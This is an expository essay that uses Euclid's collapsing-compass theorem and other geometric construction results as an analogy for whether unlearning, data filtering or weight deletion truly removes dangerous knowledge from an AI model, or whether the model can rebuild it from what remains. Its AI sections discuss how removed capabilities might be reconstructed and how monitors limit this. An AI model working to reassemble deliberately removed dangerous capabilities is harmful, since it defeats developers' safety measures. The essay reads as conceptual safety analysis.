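# Whether removing a capability from an AI system limits what it can do when the remaining abilities can rebuild it

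## The theorem, the AI question and the argument that links them

The compass equivalence theorem is a result in plane geometry about rigid and collapsing compasses. A rigid compass keeps its opening when a geometer lifts it from the page, so the geometer can measure a distance in one place and draw a circle of that radius in another. A collapsing compass can also draw a circle around a given centre and through a given point, but it closes when lifted, so it can't transfer a distance directly. The theorem states that anything a geometer can construct with a rigid compass and an unmarked straightedge can also be constructed with a collapsing compass and an unmarked straightedge.

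Euclid proved this around 300 BC, as the second proposition in Book I of the *Elements*. Clark University's *Proposition 2* counts four circles and two lines in his method for copying a distance to a new place. In McGill University's *The Collapsing Compass*, the computer scientist Godfried Toussaint describes the result as the earliest proof that two models of computation are equivalent. A model of computation, in this sense, is a list of permitted operations plus everything one can do by repeating and combining them. Removing "carry a distance" from the geometer's list means drawing more circles, but the geometer can still construct all the same figures.

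AI developers also remove capabilities from their models. Knowledge of virology can help people make vaccines or pathogens, so a developer may want to remove it from a model while keeping the rest of the model's knowledge of biology. How much this limits the model depends on whether it can rebuild what was removed from its remaining biology, chemistry and general reasoning. If it can, the removal may only slow the model down.

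### Primitives, reach and rebuilding

A pocket calculator with broken keys is enough to explain the vocabulary. In the 1970s a graduate student at MIT taped over all the keys except 0, 1, + and − on some calculators and asked a class of second graders to make the display show 1974. Judah Schwartz, the student's teacher, tells the story in the University of Haifa's *What Do You Do With A Broken Calculator?*. Adding 1 nearly two thousand times would have worked, but some of the children saw that they could add 1000 once, 100 nine times, 10 seven times and 1 four times, twenty-one numbers in all. A fourth grader later needed only nine numbers, starting with 1111 and three 111s.

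The free keys are the calculator's *primitives*. A primitive is any basic operation, fact or tool that a system can use directly. The system's *reach* is everything it can produce by combining its primitives in any finite sequence. To *rebuild* a removed primitive is to get its effect by combining those that remain, and the *overhead* is the extra steps, time or money this takes. Schwartz also suggests the problem 34 × 92 on a calculator without a × key. Adding 92 thirty-four times gives 3,128, and so does adding 920 three times and 92 four times. For whole numbers, then, addition rebuilds the × key and the calculator's reach is unchanged, but the overhead depends a good deal on how clever the user is.

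Some keys matter more than others. In Meaningful Maths' *Dead Calculators*, a classroom worksheet, pupils decide whether a calculator can make every number from 1 to 20 when its only working digits and operations are 5, 2, + and −. It can, because 5 − 2 − 2 = 1, and repeating those steps adds 1 each time. If a 4 key replaces the 5 key, the calculator can't make any odd number. Both calculators have the same number of working keys, so counting keys would not reveal the difference.

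### Where an AI system keeps what it knows

The AI systems are mostly large language models, programs that learn how to produce text by processing existing text, their *training data*. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a first stage of training in which a model works through billions or trillions of examples. When the model makes a mistake, the training procedure adjusts its *weights*, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between its many small processing units. After training, the model can run without the training data. What it has learned about a subject such as virology is in the weights, usually spread over a great many of them, so nobody can simply find the virology and delete it.

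The *context window* is the text a model can take into account at once: its instructions, the user's question, any documents the user has pasted in, and the model's own working so far. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) lists the maximum sizes by year. The original Transformer, the 2017 design that today's language models are based on, had 512 tokens, about a page. Meta's Llama 4 Scout had ten million in April 2025, enough for a shelf of long books, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a million in March 2026.

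So a fact can be missing from a model's weights and still be in its context window. In *Position*, Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) name *in-context learning*, the ability to pick up a new task solely from examples in the context window, as one of the notable abilities that came with large-scale training. In-context learning requires no change to the weights.

A model is also different from the system around it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. An *AI agent* is a system that pursues a goal over many steps with tools such as a browser, a memory store or control of a computer. Each of these has its own reach. If a developer removes a fact from the weights but leaves the browser on, the model's reach changes, but the system's may well not.

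### What "removing a capability" can mean

People use the phrase "removing a capability" for at least five different acts. One is *refusal training*, in which the developer trains the model to decline certain requests. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting refusals as a layer of behaviour on top of knowledge the model still has.

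*Unlearning* changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned something. The definition in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) also requires that performance on unrelated tasks stay the same.

*Data filtering* comes earlier. It leaves chosen material out of the training data so that the model never learns from it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) argue for acting at this stage because a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has it.

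A developer can also *delete part of the network*. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) steer one field of knowledge into a dedicated set of weights during training, then set those weights to zero. Roland and colleagues build several such compartments into one model. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* explains that a single training run with four compartments yields sixteen versions of the model, because the developer can keep or delete each compartment.

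Finally, the developer can *withdraw a tool*, such as an internet connection or access to a bank account, without changing the model itself.

Siddiqui and colleagues stress a distinction that cuts across this list, between *suppression*, which stops a model from showing a capability while the knowledge stays in the weights, and actual removal. The MIT student's calculators were a case of suppression, because the multiplication circuit still worked under the tape and a child could restore multiplication by peeling the tape off. Refusal training is also suppression, and unlearning often turns out to be. The compass comparison applies only when a capability has actually been removed, since a suppressed capability doesn't need to be rebuilt.

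### The argument under test

The worry that a system might reassemble what its developer took out is already in the literature. Barez and colleagues write that a model which has unlearned a particular chemical synthesis may reconstruct it by recombining harmless knowledge that it retains. Siddiqui and colleagues say much the same of removed knowledge in general, and cite Ilia Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who had argued in 2024 that unlearned knowledge can come back through the context window. Both papers put this forward as something that may happen, with no measurement of how often it does. Neither mentions compasses. The comparison with Euclid's theorem has no literature under that name as of late 2026, so there is no standard version of the argument to quote. Spelled out, it needs four premises:

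1. Some finite sequence of the remaining primitives has the same effect as the removed one.
2. The system, or whoever is using it, can afford to carry out that sequence.
3. Someone or something can find it.
4. The starting materials are available, and nobody interrupts the work.

Conclusion: the removal leaves the system's reach unchanged, in practice as well as on paper.

Reach, as defined above, includes anything that some finite sequence can produce, whatever it costs and whether or not anyone ever thinks of it. Under that definition, Premise 1 alone establishes the whole conclusion, which would be enough for a mathematician. The argument also includes premises about cost, discovery and working conditions because an AI developer wants to know what a system will be able to do next month for a real user with a limited budget.

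A geometer with a collapsing compass easily meets all four conditions. Euclid's construction is exact and adds only a few circles and lines. Euclid found it, and anyone can now copy it from the book. The geometer has the paper, point and line segment it requires, and can finish the work without interruption. An AI system may not meet the same conditions, so each one needs to be checked before the comparison is applied to AI.

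An AI system may fail at any of these points. One is whether the removed capability can be rebuilt from what remains. A model that can add can work out the product of 34 and 92, but it can't work out a stranger's telephone number from anything else it is likely to know, except by luck. Most of what developers want to remove, such as laboratory procedures or ways of breaking into a computer, falls between these extremes, because part of it can be worked out and part has to be known already. Developers make rebuilding more likely by trying to spare everything except the target, which leaves the model with as many primitives as they can preserve. Anthropic concedes a related difficulty with its own deletion method, which is that some dangerous capabilities might be too entangled with general knowledge for any technique to separate them cleanly.

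Whether a system has the resources to rebuild a capability is a separate question, and the answer changes over time. A chain of reasoning that runs to a hundred thousand tokens could not fit in the 512-token window of 2017, but it fits easily in a window of a million. The overhead can still be large enough to deter people. Siddiqui and colleagues defend imperfect removal on roughly this ground, arguing that if a capability takes a lot of resources to recover, most realistic attackers will be stopped, even if one with unlimited resources is not.

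A system can have every ability it needs and never discover how to combine them. The second graders and the fourth grader had the same four keys, so the shorter route to 1974 was available to all of them from the start. But a system doesn't have to find the route itself. It can get it from a user, another model or a published recipe, so one discovery can serve everyone, as Euclid's did.

Premise 4, about materials and interruption, is the only one with no counterpart in geometry. An agent may need a file that it cannot open or a chemical that it cannot buy, or someone may stop it partway. A contributor to *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually* argues that a company running its own model can inspect the context window and step in before the model finishes. Siddiqui and colleagues think that controls around the model, such as input and output filters, suit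 the problem of recombined knowledge better than changes to the training data or the weights. This approach relies on Premise 4 being false and does not dispute the other three.

How long the limit lasts depends on which premise fails. If no sequence of the remaining primitives has the right effect, the capability stays out of reach until someone adds a new primitive, even if prices fall or users become more skilled. If such a sequence exists but is too expensive, undiscovered or blocked by a monitor, the limit is real but lasts only as long as that obstacle does. A test that only records whether a model can answer today cannot distinguish these cases.

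## How a collapsing compass copies a distance

Euclid's third postulate lets a geometer draw a circle around any point and through any other point. *Proof-checking Euclid* (2017) puts the rule in symbols, which makes it easy to compare the two compasses. CI(J, A, B, C) means that J is a circle with centre A and a radius equal to the distance from B to C. The collapsing compass is the rule

A ≠ B → there is a J such that CI(J, A, A, B)

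and the rigid compass is the rule

B ≠ C → there is a J such that CI(J, A, B, C).

Only the first rule requires the centre to be one end of the distance. Ben-Ari (2022) points out in *Mathematical Surprises* that teachers often use a collapsing compass without thinking about it. A marker tied to a string draws a good circle on a whiteboard, but the teacher loses the length once their fingers slip.

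The task is to draw a circle around A with radius BC, using only the first rule. Some early readers of Euclid thought this needed no proof, because one could just draw the circle. The fifth-century philosopher Proclus, in *The Commentaries of Proclus on the First Book of Euclid's Elements*, replied that they were assuming what they had to prove, since the centre was in one place and the distance in another. In 1849 the mathematician Augustus De Morgan suggested imagining a compass that closes by itself when it leaves the paper. Heath (1925), in *The Thirteen Books of Euclid's Elements*, quotes this as the clearest way to put it.

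### Euclid's construction

Let A = (0, 0), B = (2, 0) and C = (2, 1). The distance to copy is BC = 1, and AB = 2.

1. Draw the circle around A through B and the circle around B through A. They cross at two points. Call the upper one D. It is at (1, √3).
2. Draw the circle around B through C. Extend the line from D to B until it meets this circle beyond B, at E, which is about (2.5, −0.87).
3. Draw the circle around D through E. Extend the line from D to A until it meets this circle beyond A, at F, which is about (−0.5, −0.87).
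4. Draw the circle around A through F.

Every circle here goes through a point that is already on the page, so the geometer never has to carry an open compass anywhere.

The proof that AF = BC starts with triangle ABD, whose sides are all equal because D lies on both of the first two circles (Euclid's first proposition). E and F lie on the same circle around D, so DE = DF. DE is DB plus BE, and DF is DA plus AF. Subtracting the equal lengths DB and DA leaves BE = AF. E and C lie on the same circle around B, so BE = BC, and therefore AF = BC. In the example, DE and DF are both 3, and subtracting 2 leaves 1.

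D is equally far from A and B, so a circle centered at D that crosses one arm some distance beyond B crosses the other arm the same distance beyond A.

Step 3 requires the extended line to meet the circle. *A formal system for Euclid's Elements* (2008) explains why it does. Since DA is shorter than DE, A is inside the circle around D, so a line that continues outward from A must cross it. Ben-Ari stresses that both lines must also start at D and run out through B and A. If they do, the construction works even when A is much further from B than C is.

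### The same copy without a straightedge

A geometer can also do this with the compass alone. A, B and C are the same points as before, and the other letters are reassigned.

1. Draw the circle around A through B and the circle around B through A. They cross at D = (1, √3) and D′ = (1, −√3).
2. Draw the circle around D through C and the circle around D′ through C. They cross at C and at a second point, E.
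3. Draw the circle around A through E.

The proof is by reflection. D and D′ are each equally far from A and B, so the line through them is the perpendicular bisector of AB. Reflection in this line swaps A and B. D and D′ lie on the line and stay where they are, so reflection turns each of the circles in step 2 into itself. C is on both circles, so its mirror image is too, and that image is E. Reflection preserves distances and takes B to A and C to E, so AE = BC.

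In the example, the mirror is the vertical line x = 1. It sends C = (2, 1) to E = (0, 1), which is 1 away from A. C and E are both √(5 − 2√3) from D and √(5 + 2√3) from D′, so the circles centered at D and D′ that pass through C also pass through E. Euclid's construction ended at a different point, (−0.5, −0.87), which is also 1 away from A, so the final circle is the same.

Step 2 has two special cases. If C is on the mirror, the two circles touch only at C, so E is C. The construction still works because C is equally far from A and B. If C is at D or D′, one of the circles shrinks to a point, but BC = AB, so the first circle the geometer drew is already the answer.

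### What the copy costs

The compass-only version takes five circles, where a rigid compass takes one. Euclid's version takes five circles and two lines. (Clark University's count of four circles stops at F, before the final circle.)

The equivalence theorem follows from this construction. In any construction that uses a rigid compass, the geometer can replace each step that carries a distance with the five circles. The fifth is the circle that the rigid compass would have drawn, so every crossing point that a later step needs is still there, and the geometer can ignore the other four. The straightedge steps stay the same. A rigid compass can also draw every circle that a collapsing one can, so the two compasses can construct the same points.

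A construction with n rigid-compass circles therefore takes at most 5n circles with a collapsing compass. It often takes fewer, because many circles in ordinary constructions already have their centre at one end of the distance, and each of those still takes only one circle. A geometer can also choose a method that avoids copying. To cut a line AB in half at a right angle, the method in some textbooks is to set the compass to any opening greater than half of AB and draw a circle with that radius around each end, which needs a rigid compass. Ben-Ari points out that if the opening is AB itself, a collapsing compass can draw both circles without any extra ones, because the circle around A passes through B and the circle around B passes through A.

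The factor of five is the same however long the distance is, however far the geometer has to move it and however complicated the figure is. It doesn't compound either, because a collapsing compass can draw all five circles directly, so none of them needs replacing in turn. A hundred rigid-compass circles become at most five hundred. By contrast, the child who reaches 1974 on a broken calculator by adding 1 over and over has more work to do the larger the number is. If copying a distance took one circle for every unit of length, the collapsing compass could still draw the same figures, but some would be hopelessly slow to draw. Because the factor is fixed, the rigid compass is a convenience that saves a limited amount of drawing.

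Euclid proves Proposition I.2 once and then uses it as a single step, as a programmer reuses a subroutine, so no one has to think through the five circles each time. The next proposition, I.3, shows how to cut from a longer line a piece equal to a shorter one. Proposition I.2 places a copy of the shorter line at one end of the longer, and a circle around that end, through the tip of the copy, marks the cut. Proclus drew as many as eight figures for I.3. Heath explains that he got so many only by repeating the work of I.2 within I.3, and that a single case remains if I.2 is assumed. A geometer can then add and subtract lengths. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) gets a + b by copying b onto the end of a, and a − b from I.3.

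Stanford University's *Revisiting the Mohr-Mascheroni Theorem*, named for a theorem about doing constructions without a straightedge, describes a small programming language called Construct. Each construction is a function that takes some points and returns others. Functions can call other functions, but the language has no loops or if-statements, on the grounds that Euclid's own writing has little branching and no repetition.

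### Euclid's critics and the question of cases

Many of Euclid's readers thought Proposition I.2 needed more cases than he gave it. Proclus divided the problem by the position of A, which can be to one side of the line BC, on its extension, between its ends or at one of them. He then found further cases in how the triangle is drawn and how its sides are extended. Later editors, including Lardner, Potts and Todhunter, counted eight cases, from three choices with two options each: which end of BC to join to A, which side of the joining line to put the triangle on, and which way to extend the triangle's side. Heath considered all this foreign to classical practice. Euclid usually gave one case, preferably the hardest, and left the rest to the reader.

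Extending a side in the wrong direction can produce the wrong length. Suppose C is at (2, 3), so that BC = 3 while A and B are still 2 apart. If the geometer extends the side from B back through D, the circle around B meets it 1 unit beyond D. The circle around D through that point has radius 1 and crosses the line through D and A at two points, which are 3 and 1 from A. Only the first gives a copy of BC, but a geometer following a loosely worded version of the construction could easily pick the second. Extending both sides away from D, as in the steps above, avoids the problem.

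In *A new look at Euclid's second proposition* (1993), the computer scientist Godfried Toussaint argued that Euclid's own treatment was sound and that the centuries of criticism were mostly unfounded. In his account for McGill University, he blames the early Greek commentators and later translators and expositors, and says that most textbook editions of the *Elements* contain incorrect proofs of the proposition.

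This argument relies partly on manuscripts. Theon of Alexandria revised the *Elements* in the fourth century AD, more than six hundred years after Euclid, and printed Greek editions followed his text until the nineteenth century. In 1808 François Peyrard drew attention to a Vatican manuscript that preserved an older version. Toussaint uses Peyrard's French translation of a tenth-century Greek manuscript that preserves a pre-Theon text, and Gerard of Cremona's Latin translation of an Arabic one. No copy in Euclid's own hand survives, so the manuscript evidence can't be conclusive, but it helps that the two texts were passed down through different languages.

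The claim that later proofs are wrong is much easier to check. Minnesota State University Moorhead's *Exercise 2.2. The Rusty Compass Theorem* gives students a faulty proof from a college geometry textbook and asks them to find the mistake. The proof begins like the compass-only construction, with the circle around A through B and the circle around B through A. It then reflects a point where the circle to be copied crosses the circle around A, but there may be no such point. If A and B are 2 apart and the circle to be copied has center B and radius 5, it never meets the circle around A, because every point on the circle around A is at most 4 from B. The correct version reflects C, which is already on the circle to be copied, so it doesn't need a crossing point.

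Ben-Ari shows that the construction in a proof of the same kind can give the wrong length when the radius is greater than the distance between the two centres. The diagram has the centres further apart than the radius, so the proof looks correct. Toussaint criticised the later proofs in general for depending on a diagram that didn't cover every arrangement of the points.

### When the two points coincide

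In one of Proclus's cases, A is an end of the line BC. Heath calls this case useless because the line the geometer wants is already there, and he quotes Savile's remark that nobody would ask for it unless perhaps they were mad.

A written procedure has to handle the cases where A coincides with B or C. If A is the same point as C, the construction still works and returns the circle around A through B. If A is the same point as B, the first step fails because it calls for a circle around A through A, which has no radius, so there are no crossing points and no triangle. The circle needed in that case is the one around A through C, which a collapsing compass can draw directly. A complete procedure must therefore first check whether A and B coincide, and it takes one circle if they do and five if they don't. *A formal system for Euclid's Elements* avoids the question by stating the proposition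 only for an A different from both B and C.

The mathematician Michael Beeson (2014), in *Constructive Geometry and the Parallel Postulate*, found that this matters for more than tidiness. He had been watching computer animations of Euclid's constructions, in which dragging a starting point moves the rest of the figure. In I.2, as B spirals in towards A, the copied endpoint F keeps making big circles around A.

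In the example above, B was directly to the right of A, and F was at the lower left. If B is directly above A instead, F is at the lower right, and if B is to the left, F is at the upper right. Only the direction of B from A matters here, so this happens even if B is a millionth of a unit away. F therefore doesn't approach any single position as B approaches A, and when B reaches A, no direction is left to determine F's position. The circle around A does approach a fixed circle, since its radius approaches AC, so the problem is with F, the point Euclid uses to draw it.

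Beeson works in constructive mathematics, where proving that something exists means giving a single method for making it. A proof can split into cases only if there is a way to tell which case holds. For points whose coordinates are arbitrary real numbers, there is no general way to tell whether two of them coincide, because the decimals of their coordinates could match as far as anyone has checked and still differ later. Euclid's proof of I.2 fails by this standard, and Beeson found no other essentially non-constructive proof in the first four books of the *Elements*.

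Beeson gives another proof of the proposition, which starts by constructing a point that differs from A. Given two different fixed points, α and β, the line from α to β is extended beyond β by the distance from α to A. The new point is further from α than A is, so it can't be A. The line from the new point to A is then extended beyond A by the length BC, and this extension ends at the required point. The proof works without checking whether A and B coincide. But it uses an operation that extends a line by a length taken from elsewhere, which is already a way of carrying a distance, so it answers the logical question without showing how to copy a distance with a collapsing compass.

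A geometer at a desk can avoid having to tell whether A and B are distinct by choosing a third point, P, that is plainly away from both. The geometer uses Euclid's construction to copy BC to P, then uses it again to copy the result from P to A. The first copy needs only its endpoint, not the final circle, so the two copies take nine circles in all, whether A and B are far apart, too close to tell apart or the same point.

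## Which geometric tools can be removed without loss, and which cannot

A geometer with a collapsing compass needs at most five circles where a rigid compass needs one. Without a straightedge, the geometer can still find every point that a straightedge and compass can construct, but some points take far more drawing. Without a compass, the geometer can still find all of these points if the page already has a circle with its center marked, but a straightedge alone is not enough. Without marks on the ruler, some figures become impossible to construct.

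### Removing the straightedge

By the Mohr–Mascheroni theorem, a geometer can construct with a compass alone every point that a compass and straightedge can produce. A compass can't draw a straight line, but two points determine a line even if nobody draws it, and most of Euclid's constructions come down to finding points, such as the corners of a square. Georg Mohr found such points with a compass alone in *Euclides Danicus* ("the Danish Euclid"), published in 1672, and called the undrawn lines "imaginary". Lorenzo Mascheroni made the same discovery independently and published it in 1797.

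Geometers could have done without the straightedge for the nearly two thousand years between Euclid and Mohr. Bianconi (2020), in *Georg Mohr's "Euclides Danicus"*, translates a preface in which Mohr reports that some mathematicians had doubted that constructions without a straightedge were possible and others had thought them impossible. Mohr's book stayed obscure until 1928, so its publication didn't help Mascheroni, who had to rediscover the result.

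Mohr admitted that the constructions were easier with a ruler, but he wanted to know what the compass could do alone. He left nearly all the proofs to his readers.

Every new point in a compass-and-straightedge construction is where two circles, a line and a circle, or two lines cross. A compass alone can find where two circles cross, so a proof that the straightedge is unnecessary only has to cover the two cases that involve lines.

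Suppose a circle of radius 2 is centred at (0, 0), and an undrawn line passes through (−1, 1) and (1, 1). The geometer draws a circle around each of those two points, through (0, 0). These circles cross again at (0, 2), the mirror image of the centre in the line. A circle of radius 2 around (0, 2) then crosses the original circle at (√3, 1) and (−√3, 1), where the undrawn line meets it. The method works because every point on the line is equally far from the centre and its mirror image. With a collapsing compass, the method takes at most seven circles, two for the reflection and five to copy the radius. It fails if the line goes through the centre, because the centre is then its own mirror image. Mohr has a separate construction for that case.

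Two lines are harder. In 1890 August Adler proved the theorem with *inversion*, a way of turning lines into circles. Inversion in a circle with centre O and radius r swaps a point at distance d from O with the point in the same direction at distance r²/d. Points close to O go far away, and distant points come close. A line that misses O becomes a circle through O. This gives a method for finding where two lines cross:

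1. Draw a circle whose centre O is on neither line.
2. Reflect O in each line and invert the reflection. The result is the centre of the circle that the line becomes.
3. Draw both of those circles through O. They cross again at a point Y.
4. Invert Y to get the point where the lines cross.

To invert a point P in a circle with center O, the geometer draws a circle centered at P that passes through O and marks the two points where it crosses the inversion circle. The geometer then draws a circle through O centered at each of those points. These two circles meet at O and at the inverse of P.

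### Lines that are almost parallel

If P is less than r/2 from O, the circle around P through O is too small to reach the inversion circle. The geometer then has to double the distance from O to P until it is long enough, invert the new point, and double the result the same number of times.

Mohr doubles a length AB by drawing the circle around A through B and, with the same opening, stepping the compass around it three times from B. Each step covers 60°, so the last one lands directly opposite B. With a collapsing compass, this takes four circles. When two lines are almost parallel, they cross far away, which puts Y very close to O, so the geometer has to double many times.

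Alex Ozdemir and Jackson Warley found an argument that every compass-only method has this problem, which Ozdemir presents in Stanford University's account of Construct, the programming language for geometry that has no loops. It uses two lines, one through (0, 1) and (1, 1) and the other through (0, 0) and (1, 1/n). The second line rises by 1/n for every unit across, so it meets the first at (n, 1). If n is 1,000, the lines cross about a thousand units away, although the four starting points are all less than 2 units apart.

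Ozdemir defines the *diameter* of a figure as the greatest distance between any two points in it. The radius of a new circle is a distance between two points already in the figure, so it can't be more than the diameter. The centre is also in the figure. From any existing point to the new circle is therefore at most one diameter to the centre plus one more to the edge, and opposite points on the circle are at most two diameters apart. So each circle at most doubles the diameter. The figure starts with a diameter below 2, which means that after k circles the diameter is below 2 × 2ᵏ. The crossing point is more than n away from (0, 0), so the geometer needs

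2 × 2ᵏ > n, or k > log₂(n/2).

That comes to at least 9 circles if n is 1,000 and 19 if n is a million. A geometer with a straightedge draws two lines in either case. A rigid compass wouldn't help, because the same limit applies to its radius.

Any fixed list of compass steps therefore fails for some pair of lines. A list with ten circles fails once n reaches 2,048, and a longer list fails at some larger n. But the number of circles needed rises slowly. If the inversion circle has radius 1 and centre (0, 2), inversion takes about eight more circles each time n doubles, four to double a distance before the last inversion and four after it.

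Uspenskiy and Shen (2018), in *Algorithms and Geometric Constructions*, trace the argument in Ozdemir's account to 1990 and a related observation to Dono Kijne in 1956. Kijne noticed that the Mohr–Mascheroni theorem depends on Archimedes' axiom, the principle that enough copies of a short length will exceed any longer one. Baston and Bostock (1990), in *On the impossibility of ruler-only constructions*, conclude that whether the theorem is true depends on what "construction" means. It is true if the geometer can look at the figure first and then choose any finite sequence of steps, but false if one fixed list has to work for every figure. Reach counts any finite sequence, so the geometer loses nothing by that measure.

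A loop, such as "keep doubling until the distance is long enough", gives the geometer a single procedure for all pairs of lines. Ozdemir compares this with arithmetic. A program that can only add 1 and repeat steps a preset number of times can still compute sums, products, powers and factorials. But it can't compute the Ackermann function, which grows too fast, without a loop that can run as long as necessary.

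But Uspenskiy and Shen show that loops can also allow too much. Mathematicians generally hold that a straightedge alone can't find the midpoint between two points A and B. A program with loops can find it if every point has fractions for coordinates and the geometer starts with four points, no three of them in line and no two of the lines through them parallel. The program lists every such point and line until it reaches a line parallel to AB, which is enough to find the midpoint. This takes finitely many steps, but few people would call it a construction. The tools' reach therefore depends partly on the rules for combining them.

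### Removing the compass

A geometer with only a straightedge can draw lines and mark where they cross. If one circle and its centre are already on the page, this is enough to find every point that a compass and straightedge can produce, as Jean-Victor Poncelet conjectured in 1822 and Jakob Steiner proved in 1833. The geometer never has to draw another circle, because a centre and one point are enough to determine it.

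Geometers had been getting closer to this result since the sixteenth century, when Lodovico Ferrari and other Italian mathematicians carried out Euclid's constructions with a straightedge and a compass fixed at one opening. Mohr did the same in a book he published anonymously in 1673. Steiner's proof reduced the number of circles to one.

The centre of the circle matters because it is the midpoint of every diameter. With only a straightedge, a geometer can find a segment's midpoint if given a line parallel to it, or draw a parallel if given the midpoint, but can't construct either without being given the other. Suppose A is (0, 0), B is (2, 0), and the line one unit above AB and parallel to it is given. Let C be (0, 2). The lines from C to A and B cross the parallel at (0, 1) and (1, 1). The line from A to (1, 1) and the line from B to (0, 1) cross at (2/3, 2/3), and the line from C through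 that crossing meets AB at its midpoint, (1, 0). If the midpoint is given instead, drawing the same lines in a different order produces the parallel.

A geometer who can draw parallels can enlarge and shrink figures, and can use this to find where a line meets an undrawn circle. Suppose the circle on the page has radius 1 and centre (0, 0), and the geometer wants the points where the vertical line x = 6 meets an undrawn circle of radius 3 around (6, 0). Shrinking everything to a third of its size towards (−3, 0) moves the undrawn circle exactly onto the drawn one and the line to x = 0. This new line crosses the drawn circle at (0, 1) and (0, −1), and enlarging again gives (6, 3) and (6, −3). A few special arrangements need extra steps, but the number of lines does not grow with the undrawn circle's size or distance.

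In 1904 Francesco Severi proved that even a small arc of the circle is enough, as long as the centre is there too. If the centre is missing, a whole circle is not enough. The standard proof, which Shen (2018), in *Hilbert's Error?*, traces to David Hilbert, relies on distorting the page. If the circle has radius 1 and centre (0, 0), one suitable distortion moves each point (x, y) to

((5x + 3)/(5 + 3x), 4y/(5 + 3x)).

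The distortion keeps straight lines straight and maps the circle onto itself, but it moves the centre to (3/5, 0). If some sequence of lines led to the centre, its distorted copy would be the same construction on the same circle, yet it would end at (3/5, 0), which is not the centre.

Shen points out a gap in this proof. The instructions might include a check, such as whether two lines are parallel, and the distortion can change the answer. Or the construction might produce several points, including the centre, and the distortion could move one of the others to the centre. This gap led to a mistake in 1912, when Detlef Cauer used the same reasoning to argue that a straightedge can never find the centres of two circles that neither meet nor share a centre. Arseniy Akopyan and Roman Fedorov found a counterexample in 2017.

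The conclusion is still correct for one circle. Shen builds on Akopyan and Fedorov's work to repair the proof, treating a construction as a game between Alice and Bob. Alice asks for lines and crossing points. When she wants a new point, she names a region and Bob picks a point in it. She can construct the centre if she can make it appear whatever points Bob picks.

Bob can stop her if he has a stock of points and lines that contains everything she could get from it by drawing lines and marking crossings, has points in every region, and lacks the centre. To make one, he starts with a stock that meets the first two conditions and may include the centre, but whose points can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Distortions like the one above can send the centre to more places than the stock has points, so at least one sends it to a point outside the stock. Applying that distortion in reverse to the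 whole stock gives Bob a stock without the centre.

### Removing the marks from a ruler

Archimedes could divide any angle into three equal parts with a compass and a ruler that had two marks on it. Baragar, in *Constructions Using a Compass and Twice-Notched Straightedge*, gives the method. For a 60° angle with its corner at O, it goes like this:

1. Draw a circle around O with a radius equal to the distance between the marks. The two arms of the angle meet it at A and B.
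2. Extend the line from A to O beyond O.
3. Keep the edge of the ruler against B, and slide the ruler until one mark is on the circle, at R, and the other is on the extended line, at Q.

The angle at Q is 20°. QR, RO and OB are all the same length, so the triangles QRO and ROB each have two equal sides. If the angle at Q is β, the angle QOR is also β, so the angles ORB and OBR are both 2β. The angle AOB is the sum of the angles at Q and B in the triangle QOB, so it is 3β.

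Two marks on a ruler would add nothing if the geometer used them only to measure, because a compass can copy the distance between them. The extra power comes from sliding the ruler until each mark lies on a given line or circle while the edge passes through a given point, which Euclid's rules don't allow.

In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that a geometer with a compass and an unmarked straightedge can't trisect a 60° angle. Math Scholar's *Simple proofs* gives a version of the proof that needs only school algebra. It starts with two points one unit apart and determines which lengths, called *constructible numbers*, a geometer can construct from them. With these tools a geometer can add, subtract, multiply, divide and take square roots, but can't do anything else, because finding where two lines cross takes only the four arithmetic operations, and finding where a circle crosses a line or another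 circle adds at most one square root.

A *field* is a set of numbers that one can add, subtract, multiply and divide (except by zero) without leaving the set. The fractions are a field. Including √2 gives a larger field, whose numbers all have the form a + b√2, where a and b are fractions. It takes two fractions to specify each number, so this field has *degree* 2. Including √3 as well gives numbers of the form a + b√2 + c√3 + d√6, so the degree is 4. A new square root either is already in the field or doubles the degree. The degree is therefore always a power of two, however many lines and circles the geometer draws.

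In Archimedes' figure, if the radius is 1, the distance from O to Q is 2 cos 20°. Call it y. The formula cos 3θ = 4 cos³θ − 3 cos θ, with θ = 20°, gives

y³ − 3y − 1 = 0.

If this equation could be split into simpler ones with fractions as coefficients, one of its solutions would be a fraction. The only candidates are 1 and −1, because the numerator and denominator would both have to divide 1. Putting in 1 gives −3 and −1 gives 1, so neither is a solution. The smallest field that contains y therefore has degree 3, and its numbers have the form a + by + cy².

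When one field contains another, the degree of the smaller divides the degree of the larger. If the geometer could construct y, a field whose degree is a power of two would contain a field of degree 3, but 3 doesn't divide any power of two. So the geometer can't construct y. The geometer can't construct a 20° angle either, because y would be easy to construct from it.

No combination of the remaining tools can change the power-of-two degree, which makes it an invariant. Unlike with crossing lines, a loop doesn't help here, because any program that stops has drawn only finitely many lines and circles.

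The invariant rules out exact trisection for some angles. Math Scholar notes that a right angle is easy to trisect, since a geometer can construct 30° by halving an angle of an equilateral triangle. A geometer can also get as close as they like to 20°, a third of 60°, because halving an angle twice gives a quarter of it, and 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … adds up to 1/3. For 60°, the first five terms give about 19.98°, an error too small to notice when cutting wood.

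Baragar shows that a marked ruler can also produce cube roots, and even solutions to some fifth-degree equations that no formula built from roots can solve. But each step either leaves the degree unchanged or multiplies it by 2, 3, 5 or 6, so the degree never has a prime factor other than 2, 3 or 5. The marked ruler therefore can't produce a regular polygon with 23 sides, which needs a degree divisible by 11, or one with 29 sides, which needs a degree divisible by 7.

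### What separates the cases

Copying a distance with a collapsing compass takes a fixed number of extra steps, so a geometer can plan for them. Without a straightedge, the number of extra steps grows, so what a geometer can construct in practice depends on how many circles they can draw. With 20 circles, no method can find the crossing in Ozdemir's example if it is more than about two million units away. More circles would extend that distance, but any fixed number of circles still has a limit.

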